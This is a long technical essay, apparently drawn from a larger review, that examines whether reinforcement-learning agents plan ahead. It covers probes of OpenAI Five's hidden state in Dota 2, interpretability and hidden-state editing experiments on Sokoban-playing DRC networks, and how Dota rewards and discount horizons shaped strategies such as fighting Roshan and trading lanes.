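To get yes-or-no predictions, Raiman and colleagues counted any output above a threshold as a yes. They don't give the threshold's value, which strongly affects how early a probe can detect an attack. With a threshold of 0.5, even a perfect probe couldn't detect an attack that was certain to happen more than 83 seconds ahead, or one with a 70% chance more than 40 seconds ahead. With a threshold of 0.3, the limits would be 144 and 102 seconds. The upper end of the 30-to-90-second range may therefore reflect the probes' settings rather than how far ahead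 the hidden state reached. In the abstract, they describe subgoals found "minutes before they are executed", which is more than the reported lead times support, although the method could easily have missed longer ones.

Only the win prediction had no discount (γ = 1), so it could give a strong signal at any distance.

### How the predictions changed during training

Raiman and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 self-play games, after choosing the threshold on 4,000 others. They measured recall, the share of actual events that a probe predicted, and F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of its predictions that came true. Their plots show F1 scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.85 and recall of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 across versions of the agent. Predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, number 56,000, while predictions of the team's own objectives were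 already at their best around version 10,000.

They also recorded how long before each event a probe first predicted it correctly. These lead times were longer at version 56,000 than at version 0, the start of training. The comparison leaves out events that the probes missed. It also doesn't show when the lead times increased, so they could have reached their final length within the first few days.

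These versions almost certainly came from Rerun, the second agent, which never had a horizon above 360 seconds. The paper describes them as stages of OpenAI Five and gives that agent's final discount factor, which corresponds to a horizon of 840 seconds. But Berner and colleagues print the same win predictions, for versions 0 to 56,000, and identify them as Rerun's. OpenAI Five had gone through about 220,000 versions by April 2019.

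Rerun reached version 10,000 after roughly nine days, when its discount horizon was 180 seconds. The horizon only began to rise to 360 seconds at version 23,000, on day 20. Probes therefore predicted the team's own tower attacks best while the horizon was still 180 seconds, and doubling it didn't lead to a new peak.

The longer horizon may still have affected planning. The probes were poor at detecting any planning it added, because their two-minute discount meant that even a firm plan to destroy a tower in five minutes would produce an output of only 0.08. Predictions of enemy objectives improved after the horizon rose, but they had already been improving before then.

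The early peak shows that the agent could become much stronger without its attacks becoming easier to predict. Between versions 15,000 and 54,000, Rerun improved so much that the later version would win practically every game against the earlier one. Stronger opponents may have made attacks less certain to succeed, which would cancel out any improvement in the hidden state. Or the agent may have improved mainly at other things, such as fighting once it arrived.

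### Attacks in the matches against OG

The clearest examples come from the two games in which OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG. A little over 18 minutes into the first game, the probes predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map. Fifty-five seconds later, OpenAI Five was about to attack them. By then the probes also predicted attacks on towers inside OG's base, which began 29 seconds later.

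Someone who knows Dota 2 could probably have predicted the attack on the middle towers from the map, even though the sequence looks like a two-stage plan. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five had killed three of OG's heroes in a row at roughly the 18-minute mark and then gathered all its own heroes in the middle lane. Dead heroes stay out of the game for a while, so the middle towers had few defenders and faced five attackers. If that attack succeeded, attacking the base would be the natural next step.

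In the second game, at 24:11, the probes predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. By 24:38 OpenAI Five had approached the tower, and the probes also predicted an attack on a second tower, on the left side of OG's base. At 25:14 one of OG's heroes arrived to defend the second tower, and the probes stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

Raiman and colleagues interpret such changes as signs that the agent is reconsidering its plan. The sequence rules out a fixed routine that ignores the opponent. But a forecast based on the visible map would have changed in the same way, because an attack on a defended tower is less likely to succeed.

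In another episode from the first game, two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, were attacking a tower at the bottom of the map, and the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell back to zero. Half a minute later the tower fell anyway, to OpenAI Five's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that march along each lane. The probes had evidently learned to predict which heroes would take part as well as which towers were about to fall, though two heroes running away from a tower are also easy to recognise on the map.

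### Comparing the lead times with the training spans

Thirty to 90 seconds is 14 to 42 times the backpropagation window, and about one to three segments. It is well within every relevant discount horizon, at between a sixth and a half of Rerun's first horizon of 180 seconds and no more than about a ninth of OpenAI Five's final one. Even with the 180-second horizon, a reward 90 seconds away keeps 61% of its weight, so the agent had an ordinary incentive to prepare for attacks this far ahead.

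The window limits what the network can learn to remember, but a forecast may not need memory, so the comparison with the window is less remarkable than it sounds. The network can forecast 90 seconds ahead using only its current observations. The probes, for example, had no memory and learned from 34-second segments, yet they predicted events up to 90 seconds away because bootstrapping carried the labels back to earlier time steps.

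The lead times would show that the LSTM had overcome its short training window only if the predictions depended on information from much earlier that was no longer in its observations. Raiman and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Forecasts without intentions

Several of the probes predicted events that the agent can't have intended. For example, the hidden state could be used to predict a hero's death, which OpenAI Five was trying to prevent. The predicted chance of death rose sharply when enemies closed in on the hero, and in one case it fell again as the hero escaped towards the home base.

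The win prediction extended by far the furthest ahead. After the fight at 18 minutes in the first OG game, the predicted chance of winning rose to 95%, more than ten minutes before the game ended. The agent may have predicted this without working out how it would win, since even spectators with little experience can estimate who is ahead, as Berner and colleagues point out. Version 5,000 of Rerun, a much weaker player, could already partly predict which situations lead to victory.

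We would expect the hidden state to contain forecasts whether or not it also contained plans, because the value function also depends on it. OpenAI rewarded the agent for destroying towers and subtracted the opponents' average reward, so a good value estimate has to account for which towers are likely to fall on both sides. Training therefore pushed the LSTM to represent much of what the probes later found.

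The enemy objectives offer a partial way to tell forecasts from intentions. In self-play, the same network controls both teams, but their hidden states are separate, so the defenders' hidden states can contain only predictions of the attackers' intentions, not the intentions themselves. If a probe could predict the same attack much earlier from an attacker's hidden state than from a defender's, the difference might come from intention, but it might also come from visibility, since the attackers' own positions are always visible to them. The published scores for team and enemy objectives aren't directly comparable, because the team objectives concern whether one particular hero will take part, while the enemy objectives concern anything the opposing team destroys.

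### The missing baseline

A better test would be to train a second set of probes on the agent's observations alone and measure how much the hidden state adds. Raiman and colleagues report no such baseline. It could have been strong, because the observations include the positions of all visible heroes, the destination of any that are teleporting, the recent health of each building, whether a unit is attacking, and the hero's own previous action.

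Version 0, a network with random weights, serves as an approximate baseline, apparently by accident. The probes could still predict some events in advance from its hidden state. An untrained network has no plans, but its LSTM carries a scrambled version of its recent observations. The increase in lead time from version 0 to version 56,000 is therefore a rough estimate of what training added, although it doesn't separate better forecasting from any planning. It is also unclear from the paper whether all versions were tested on the same games. If each version played its own games, the events would have differed too, because untrained agents attack towers more or less at random.

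Networks can also predict a good deal about such games without access to a player's thoughts. *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2018) used about 300,000 recorded games of Honour of Kings, which is similar to Dota 2. Its network predicted from the state of the game where a player would attack next and which major objective, such as a tower or the base, the player would go for. A system that used these predictions to guide its heroes won 48% of its games against human teams from the top 1% of players.

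*Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls a similar prediction the player's "global intent", although its network infers this from current and past game frames. When trained without this prediction, the agent won only 31 of 100 games against the full version. However, players in the data attacked something every 6.5 seconds on average, so many of the predictions concerned the very near future.

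Some events in Dota 2 are harder to predict. In *Time to Die* (2019), Katona, Spick and colleagues trained a network without memory to predict deaths in 7,311 professional and semi-professional matches. It received 287 facts about each hero, including heroes that the other team couldn't see. It predicted about 73% of deaths within the next five seconds, and 38% of its warnings were correct, far better than chance for an event that occurs in only about 1% of the data. But in preliminary tests, precision dropped drastically as they widened the window towards 20 seconds. Tower attacks are probably easier to predict than deaths, since towers don't move and a team usually has to gather before it can destroy one, so predicting them 90 seconds ahead is less impressive than predicting deaths that early would be.

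Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) ran the missing kind of baseline on Sokoban in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained some networks to predict an agent's next five moves from the board and current move alone, and others to predict them with the agent's internal state as well. For MuZero, a program that explicitly searches through future moves, adding the most explored line of its search raised the share of fully correct predictions from 40% to 87%.

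Chung and colleagues found only a moderate improvement for an agent built on a convolutional LSTM, a variant suited to images, and a similar one for an agent with no LSTM, which they class as non-planning. They couldn't tell whether these internal states contained plans or described the board in a form that was easier to learn from. They also tried to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen square within five moves, but the internal states of these two agents didn't help. The square had no effect on the reward, so the networks may not have represented it.

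For OpenAI Five, a baseline would therefore have settled less than one might hope. If the visible game had predicted tower attacks just as well and as early, the case for stored plans would have collapsed. If the hidden state had done better, the difference could still have come from a more convenient summary of the game, or from remembering where hidden enemies had gone. A further check would have been to clear the hidden state in the middle of an approach to a tower. If the same prediction came back within a second or two and the heroes carried on, they would hardly have needed a stored plan. (If they became confused, it would be harder to interpret, because the agent had never experienced a sudden loss of memory in training.)

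The difference between an intention and a reliable forecast may not matter much to human teammates. OpenAI (2019) also held a game at the OG event in which people and agents played on the same teams, and Raiman and colleagues report that the agents could communicate parts of their plans to the people. A player who learns that a teammate is about to attack a tower can join the attack in either case.

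Raiman and colleagues read OpenAI Five's hidden state without altering it, so they couldn't check whether changing it to indicate a different tower would have sent the heroes there. That check matters for deciding whether the LSTM planned. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made that kind of change in a Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

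## Reading and altering plans in networks that play Sokoban

Checking whether an agent acts on a plan is much easier in Sokoban than in Dota 2, because we know what a Sokoban plan should look like. The player has to push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The sequence of box pushes contains most of the solution to a level. Researchers can look for that sequence in a network's hidden state, change part of it, and see whether the agent pushes the boxes somewhere else.

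### A network without built-in search

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether an agent could learn to plan without a planning method built into its design. Their network, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), consists of convolutional LSTM layers. The hidden state of a convolutional LSTM has a small set of numbers for each square of the board, rather than one long list. The network updates each set using the numbers for that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board.

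The DRC stacks several of these layers and runs the whole stack several times before each move. Most of the later work examines DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs them three times, for a total of nine layers of computation per move. It has no model of the game's rules and no procedure for trying out moves in advance.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels. I2A, which simulates future moves with a learned model of the game, solved 84%, and a network of ordinary LSTM layers solved 74%. Guez and colleagues also made trained networks wait at the start of a level for up to ten steps, during which their actions had no effect. These thinking steps raised the DRC's success on harder levels by about 5% but didn't help an ordinary LSTM. The board didn't change during the wait, so the DRC must have been using the extra computation to get closer to a solution.

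Guez and colleagues trained their network over short spans, with a discount factor of γ = 0.97 (a horizon of 33 steps), a backpropagation window of 20 steps, and episodes of at most 120 steps. They report that the low discount factor, together with the way they smoothed the learning targets, made training more stable and reduced peak performance only slightly. The later studies trained their own copies of the network with the same discount factor and 20 steps of play at a time.

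### Pushes that a probe can predict 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and then looked for plans in its hidden state. For each square, their main probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box from there, if it ever does. The probe is linear, so it computes only weighted sums of the 192 numbers that the network's three layers hold for that square. On a set of especially hard levels, it predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Its F1 score over all steps was 86.4%.

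Fifty steps is one and a half discount horizons, but a reward that far away still keeps 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, of its weight, so a 50-step plan is consistent with the discount. Finishing a level earns 10 points and getting a single box onto a target earns 1, so finishing is worth more than an immediate point if it is no more than 75 steps away. The agent therefore has good reason to avoid a push that earns a point now but prevents it from finishing the level.

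It is also two and a half times as long as the backpropagation window, but the whole board is always visible, so the network doesn't need memory to work it out.

Bush and colleagues compared probes trained on the hidden state around each square with probes trained on the board itself, a kind of baseline that OpenAI Five's decoders lacked. When the probes could see a three-by-three patch of squares, the board probes reached F1 scores of about 41% for the direction of a future push, and the hidden-state probes reached 92% to 94%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hidden state at one square may already contain information from the whole board, while the board probes saw only nine squares. The scores do show that the network had computed where the boxes would go, but not whether it used the result.

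### Editing the hidden state

To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the hidden state in the middle of a level. Suppose the agent is about to push a box up, and we want it to push the box right. The probe has a list of weights p for "right", and its score for that direction is p·h, where h is the hidden state at the box's square. The edit is

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − p·h).

This is the smallest change to the hidden state that raises the score to a chosen value α. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They had to tune α because a small value may not change the action and a large one can make the agent act at random.

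The edit changed the agent's action in the intended way in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as moving a box against a wall when the box would have to leave the wall to reach its target. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also report a best-case figure of 82.5%. They tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success if at least one worked without making the level unsolvable. This measure is more generous because it allows three attempts, but it also avoids counting it as a failure when the network does not make an obviously bad push.

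They made the same test with probes for other facts about the future.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's own moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

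In the third row, the next box could be predicted fairly well from the hidden state, but changing that prediction hardly ever changed what the agent did. Reading a plan out of a network therefore doesn't alone show that the plan guides the agent's actions. The decoders for OpenAI Five's next tower could have had the same problem.

These edits test only the push that the agent is about to make, so they don't show that changing a push planned for 50 steps later would change what happens then. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped making edits that favoured a bad plan, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it instead.

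The interventions by Bush and colleagues cover longer stretches of play. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then altered the hidden state so that the squares on the short route indicated "never" and one square at the start of the long route indicated the direction to take. They left the rest of the long route unaltered. If the hidden state holds the agent's plan, the network should complete the long route and follow it to the end.

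Editing the hidden state usually made the agent take the new route. In levels that tested the agent's own path, edits to the three layers succeeded 90% to 99% of the time. In levels that tested a box's path, they succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, with the best results in the last layer. Edits with random values of similar size succeeded in about 30% of the agent-path levels and 4% to 32% of the box-path levels. Probes also detected the new route in the hidden state before the agent had followed it.

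The levels were simple, and Bush and colleagues had to renew the "never" marks at every step, so the network's plan may have kept reverting to the short route. Still, the result meets the definition of a causal plan much more fully than any evidence from Dota 2 does, because changing a readable plan changed the agent's later moves.

### A map of pushes that grows from both ends

The network evidently stores its plan as a map rather than as a schedule of actions. Each square that the agent or a box will enter or leave is marked with the direction of that move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from the whole hidden state of a layer, and these did only slightly better than probes that used the board. When we say that the network plans 50 steps ahead, we are counting the steps the agent takes to reach that part of the map.

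Bush and colleagues watched these maps develop over the first few steps of a level. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, until they met. Some early routes were impossible, for instance because the agent couldn't get behind a box to push it, and longer ones replaced them. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, then one route changed. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the network found a way around it, but it sometimes kept to the old route when they removed a wall to open a shortcut.

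In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The hidden state of DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They found that 59 of these are path channels, which represent future movements of boxes or the agent and can be read without a probe. Many stand for a single direction, so a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

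A route forms roughly as follows:

1. The weights that process the picture of the board activate path channels on squares next to boxes and targets, which gives the network the beginnings and ends of possible routes.
2. Each time a layer runs, other weights copy the activation one square further in the same direction. Weaker connections start a turn, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.
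3. Walls produce negative values. The same weights that extend a route carry these values back along it and erase it from the blocked end, which leaves room for another route to grow.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, each one suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. When they removed the connections through which directions suppress each other, two equally good routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

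Short-term channels hold pushes up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold pushes about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This separation helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the second push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the agent has made the first.

The discount factor plays no part in this procedure. If it did, activation should be weaker on longer routes, since they delay the reward and take more steps. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a route of 7 squares and one of 13. They started the network with both routes already drawn in its hidden state, except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network apparently chooses whichever route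 connects first, or the one with the stronger activation if both connect at nearly the same time. Normally this favours short routes, because they have fewer squares to fill in.

So the discount factor, γ = 0.97, influenced which weights the network learned, but the trained network doesn't count future steps and discount them. How far ahead it can plan depends on how far and how quickly it can extend a route in its hidden state.

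Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues think it resembles search, since the network drops routes that don't work and replaces them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a stricter definition, which requires an agent to form several plans, predict how good each one would be, and choose the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) doesn't do this. They couldn't find a separate value for each plan in the hidden state, and the levels where the network needed more thinking steps didn't tend to be the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

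In the work on path channels, the network can briefly hold two routes for the same box before keeping one. It chooses by comparing how strongly each route is activated on a square where they conflict, and that strength mostly reflects which route is closer to completion. There is still no evidence that it compares the expected rewards of whole plans.

### Longer plans without longer training spans

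The network plans different distances ahead even when the discount horizon and the backpropagation window stay the same, so neither setting fixes how far ahead it plans.

Thinking time alone affects which levels the network can solve. Bush and colleagues built levels with a box and a target at the end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box next to it. The network can earn a point at once by pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target, but this blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. It has to detect this before its first move. With a corridor of 2 squares, it solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. To solve half of them, it needed one thinking step with a corridor of 6 squares, two with 10 squares and three with 14.

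Each extra thinking step thus let the agent plan about four squares further ahead. In the longest corridors, probes showed a route growing back from the far end while the agent waited. The agent planned to take the easy point until the route reached the entrance, then changed its plan and pushed the nearer box out of the way. All these runs used one trained network, so the training span was the same throughout.

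Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar in ordinary levels. Six thinking steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7%, and the plans in the hidden state became longer and more accurate during the wait. The levels the network could solve only with more thinking tended to have longer solutions. Without the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels. But success fell slightly after 16 thinking steps, and the network could no longer solve one level if it had to wait 32 steps or more.

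The network also learned to give itself extra time to compute. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it was, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, and four steps of pacing also reduce the weight of all later rewards by 11%. But a wrong push can forfeit the 10 points for finishing the level, so training can favour pacing if it prevents enough mistakes.

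There is good evidence that these cycles help the network. Most began in the first five steps of a level. When a cycle started, the plan in the hidden state was worse than at comparable moments in other levels, with an F1 score of 51% against 68%, and it then improved about 60% faster per step. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the beginning removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves it had made after the cycle for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

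They also trained new networks that could stand still. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the networks did it and the less they walked in circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same. Some of the circles were probably accidental, but most seem to have given the networks time to finish their plans.

A smaller network, DRC(1,1), plans less far ahead. It has one layer, which runs once per move, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained it with the same settings as the larger network. Their probe for box pushes reached an F1 score of 72.3%, predicting pushes in the near future well but distant ones less well. Like the larger network, DRC(1,1) paced, and thinking steps improved its plans, but extra time didn't enable it to solve levels with longer solutions. The route-growing mechanism probably explains this, because activation can move only one square each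 time a layer runs, so a network with nine layer runs per move can extend a route much faster than one with a single run. DRC(1,1) also has about a quarter fewer parameters, which may account for some of the difference.

Plans can also grow during training while all the time spans used in training stay fixed. Most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared in the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. Bush and colleagues examined their network every million steps for the first 50 million, and found that it gained more from thinking time when probes could read its plans better.

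### Plans in a network without memory

These networks rely heavily on memory. In their 2025 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared what the path channels had stored from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute those values from the current board and its other channels. The number of medium levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also cleared 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced it by 41.3%. The network therefore carries its plan from step to step, even though the current board contains everything needed to recompute the plan.

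A 20-step window is enough to teach this, because a plan already helps with the very next move.

But an agent can have a readable plan without an LSTM. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves. A probe for box pushes reached an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. They tested the ResNet on medium levels and the DRC on hard ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The ResNet's plans formed within a single move, as information passed through the layers. As we would expect, they didn't improve from one step to the next.

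The ResNet's backpropagation window is effectively a single step, so a lead time of 50 steps needn't depend on memory at all.

The ResNet solved 59% of the medium levels and DRC(3,3) solved 77%, so carrying a plan forward probably helps. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the ResNet's plan as causal too, but they report only prediction results for it and no experiment in which they edited its internal state.

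### Levels larger than those in training

A convolutional network can in principle work on a board of any size because it uses the same weights on every square. Only the last part of the DRC, which turns the hidden state into a move, requires a 10-by-10 board. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with simple probes for the next action. The probes chose the same move as the original part about 78% of the time on medium levels. The modified network still solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions, and the largest of these had three to four times the area. One of the larger levels required 128 thinking steps.

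They then tested the network on zig-zag levels, which are long but not difficult. The agent has to push boxes from left to right through a series of vertical lanes, and there is only one route. The network solved these levels up to a size of 15 by 15. From 16 by 16 onwards, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but never completed the route, however much thinking time it was given.

Thinking time doesn't help here because the signal fades. In another large level, of 40 by 40 squares, Taufeeque and colleagues saw that activation in the path channels weakened as a route lengthened, and that routes stopped growing after 10 to 15 squares. The training levels had a playable area of only 8 by 8 squares, and half of them had solutions of 30 steps or fewer. The weights had become strong enough for routes of that size, and nothing in training required them to be stronger.

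They therefore multiplied two sets of weights, which update and maintain the hidden state, by 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved the 40 by 40 level with the same method, although the paper gives the factor as 1.2 in one place and 1.4 in another. Larger factors could make the network unstable. In one case, the plan got stuck in a loop while activation on other squares changed at random.

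Even if a 25 by 25 level has only the five lanes of the 15 by 15 one, its route is roughly 100 squares long. That is three discount horizons and nearly as long as a training episode. The network may not have held the entire route in its hidden state at once. But the change that let it solve these levels did not alter the discount factor, the window or the training episodes. The limit was how quickly the network's own signal faded, and the network had learned that rate from the size of the training levels.

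### How much of this applies to Dota 2

None of these studies retrained the network with a different discount factor (γ) and then measured its plans. They show that plan length can vary a great deal while γ stays at 0.97, but not how it would change if γ were 0.9 or 0.99. OpenAI's experiment with resumed training is the closer evidence on that, although it measured win rates rather than plans.

Sokoban also makes long plans unusually easy to form and keep. The board is fully visible, each move has a certain result, and there is no opponent, so a route that is correct at the first step will still be correct 50 steps later. In Dota 2, an enemy hero can appear from an unseen part of the map and spoil any plan, so it may be better to plan less far ahead or to keep several possibilities in mind. The Sokoban networks offer little evidence about keeping several possibilities in mind, since they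 settle on one route for each box and don't seem to weigh complete plans against each other. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, but that is still very different from facing five opponents who are trying to win.

A step also means something different in the two games. Fifty decisions take OpenAI Five less than seven seconds. Its decoders predicted attacks on towers 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or about 225 to 675 decisions. These lead times are far longer than those in Sokoban, but the evidence that the agent was acting on the decoded information is much weaker.

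The DRC's hidden state also has a place for every square of the board, so it can represent a route square by square, whereas OpenAI Five's LSTM had 4,096 units in no spatial order. In the experiments by Guez and colleagues, the networks most like OpenAI Five's were ordinary LSTMs, which solved fewer levels than the DRC and gained nothing from thinking time. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that ordinary LSTMs, among other networks, may learn a different procedure from the one they found.

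## Strategies seen in play, and when they were rewarded

OpenAI Five got its reputation for foresight from people who watched it give something up during play and benefit much later. Whether the agent had to look that far ahead depends on when training first rewarded each strategy.

Berner and colleagues list all the rewards in an appendix. The table shows those that matter most for long-term strategy. The last column gives their values after scaling by game time. Every reward except the one for winning is multiplied by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played.

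| Event | Points | Who gets them | Points at 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team | 5 |
| Gaining the Aegis from Roshan | 5 | Every hero | 1.8 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero | 0.81 |
| Destroying a tower of the second row | 3 | Every hero | 1.08 |
| Destroying a tower of the third row | 4.5 | Every hero | 1.62 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero | 2.16 |
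| Collecting 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who collects it | 0.22 |
| Killing a creep, including its gold and experience | About 0.4 | The hero who kills it | 0.14 |
| Falling from full to half health | −0.56 | The hero concerned | −0.20 |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned | −0.36 |

Heroes received two thirds of the reward for destroying a building gradually, as it lost health, and the rest when it fell. OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five opposing heroes from each hero's own, so heroes gained reward by harming the other team as well as by helping their own. A setting called team spirit determined how much heroes shared their rewards with teammates. It rose from 0.3 to 1 during training, and at 1 every hero received the team's average.

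### Roshan and the Aegis

The forum comment that used OpenAI Five as an example of foresight relied on the fight against Roshan. The whole team stops collecting gold and takes heavy damage to win the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once. According to the comment, the benefit comes 20 or 30 minutes later, during a decisive fight.

The Aegis doesn't last that long. It disappears five minutes after a hero picks it up, according to two player guides, both titled *Aegis of the Immortal*, from Dota 2 Wiki and Dota Coach. The guides describe recent versions of the game, but Valve, the game's developer, had already cut the limit from ten minutes to six before OpenAI Five existed, in its *Product Update* (2012). Unless Valve lengthened it again for a while, OpenAI Five had at most six minutes to use an Aegis. Roshan also takes the item back when it returns to the map. Since an October 2013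 update listed by the Dota 2 Wiki, that has happened 8 to 11 minutes after its death.

With the final discount horizon of 840 seconds, a benefit that arrives after 5 minutes keeps 70% of its weight, and one that arrives after 25 minutes keeps 17%. With the first horizon of 60 seconds, the figures are 0.7% and about one part in 70 billion. The delayed benefit therefore easily explains why the agent that beat the champions would take the fight, but not why an agent with a one-minute horizon would.

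However, neither agent had to wait for its reward until a hero used the Aegis, because training gave every hero 5 points as soon as the team had it. Each hero nominally got the same amount for winning the game, or for collecting 833 gold. If the fight takes a minute, those 5 points are worth 1.8 at its start even with a horizon of 60 seconds. A hero that loses half its health in the fight loses 0.56 points, and regains them when it heals. The payoff delay of this strategy in training was therefore about the length of the fight.

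Other rewards arrived just as quickly. Dota 2 Wiki's *Roshan* lists a reward of 135 gold for every player on the team when Roshan dies, though it describes a later version of the game than the one OpenAI Five played. Under OpenAI's rules, that gold would add 0.8 points for each hero.

The reward for picking up the Aegis could exceed the discounted reward for winning. Suppose a team is 20 minutes into a game that it is certain to win at 38 minutes. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the 5 points for winning are discounted to 1.4, while picking up the Aegis brings 1.8 immediately. Training would therefore favor picking up the Aegis even if it made no difference to the result.

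OpenAI also had to help the agent discover that Roshan was worth fighting. Early in training, the heroes were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health in each training game, between zero and the normal amount. When its health was near zero, a few hits were enough to earn the 5 points. The agent's inputs included Roshan's maximum health, so it could learn on the easy cases and attempt harder ones as its heroes improved. A longer discount horizon would not have solved this problem, because the agent could not learn the value of the Aegis without fighting Roshan.

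The engineers knew that the Aegis helps a team win and built that into the reward. The agent still had to learn when the enemy was likely to interrupt the fight and how to use the extra life. Both require looking at most a few minutes ahead.

### Taking towers and trading lanes

In June 2018, when its agent had begun to beat amateur teams, OpenAI described another strategy. The agent gathered its heroes to attack towers when they could have been farming (killing creeps for gold). Professional teams set similar priorities. OpenAI called map control a long-term reward and gold a short-term one, and said the agent's choice strengthened its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

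The agent's discount horizon was already much longer than a minute by then. OpenAI had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it described as raising the half-life of future rewards (the delay at which they lose half their weight) from 46 seconds to five minutes. A half-life is about 69% of the discount horizon, so the horizon had risen from 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes.

Attacking a tower didn't require such a long horizon, though, because a hero that left a few creeps alone to attack a tower was giving up one short-term reward for another. An outer tower brought each hero 2.25 points, 1.5 of them during the attack. Even if all the points came only when the tower fell, a tower that fell in one minute would be worth about five creeps killed right now with a horizon of either 444 or 840 seconds, and two with a horizon of 60 seconds.

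These are the rewards of the final system. In 2018, OpenAI wrote only that the reward consisted mostly of statistics players follow, such as wealth, kills and deaths. But Berner and colleagues report that they chose the rewards at the start of the project and made only minor changes later, so the agent of June 2018 probably earned points for towers too.

The second strategy was to give up its own "safe lane" to take control of the enemy's, which OpenAI Five did repeatedly. Lanes are the three paths along which creeps walk from one base to the other, and a team's safe lane is one it can defend more easily. Taking the enemy's safe lane moved the fighting to a place that was hard for the enemy to defend. Professional teams had adopted this strategy only in the preceding few years. The commentator William Lee, known as Blitz, told OpenAI that he had played for eight years before a professional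 team explained it to him.

A person needs some understanding of the later game to see why the trade is good. The agent could learn to make it from rewards that came sooner, because OpenAI subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own. If the trade makes the enemy's strongest hero miss ten creeps, the enemy team loses about 4 points, or 0.8 per hero, which raises the reward of each OpenAI Five hero by 0.8. If each team destroys an outer tower, the rewards for the towers cancel out. The net reward from the trade therefore becomes positive as soon as the enemy has lost more gold, experience and health than OpenAI Five has, which might take a few seconds or a few minutes. OpenAI published no record of the rewards during these trades, so we can't tell how often the net reward became positive that quickly.

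The agent may also have valued the lane for what it would bring ten minutes later. Its horizon of several minutes gave it an incentive to do so, and its value function could have learned the connection. We can't tell from watching the games which reward led the agent to trade lanes, because both the early and the late rewards favoured the trade.

Agents did learn some preparation without a specific reward for it. In creep blocking, a player walks in front of the team's own creeps to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy's creeps closer to home, where it is safer to fight. OpenAI had taught an earlier agent to do this by rewarding it, but a later agent, trained for games of two against two, learned it without that reward. The later agent must have learned it from the advantage that followed when the creeps met.

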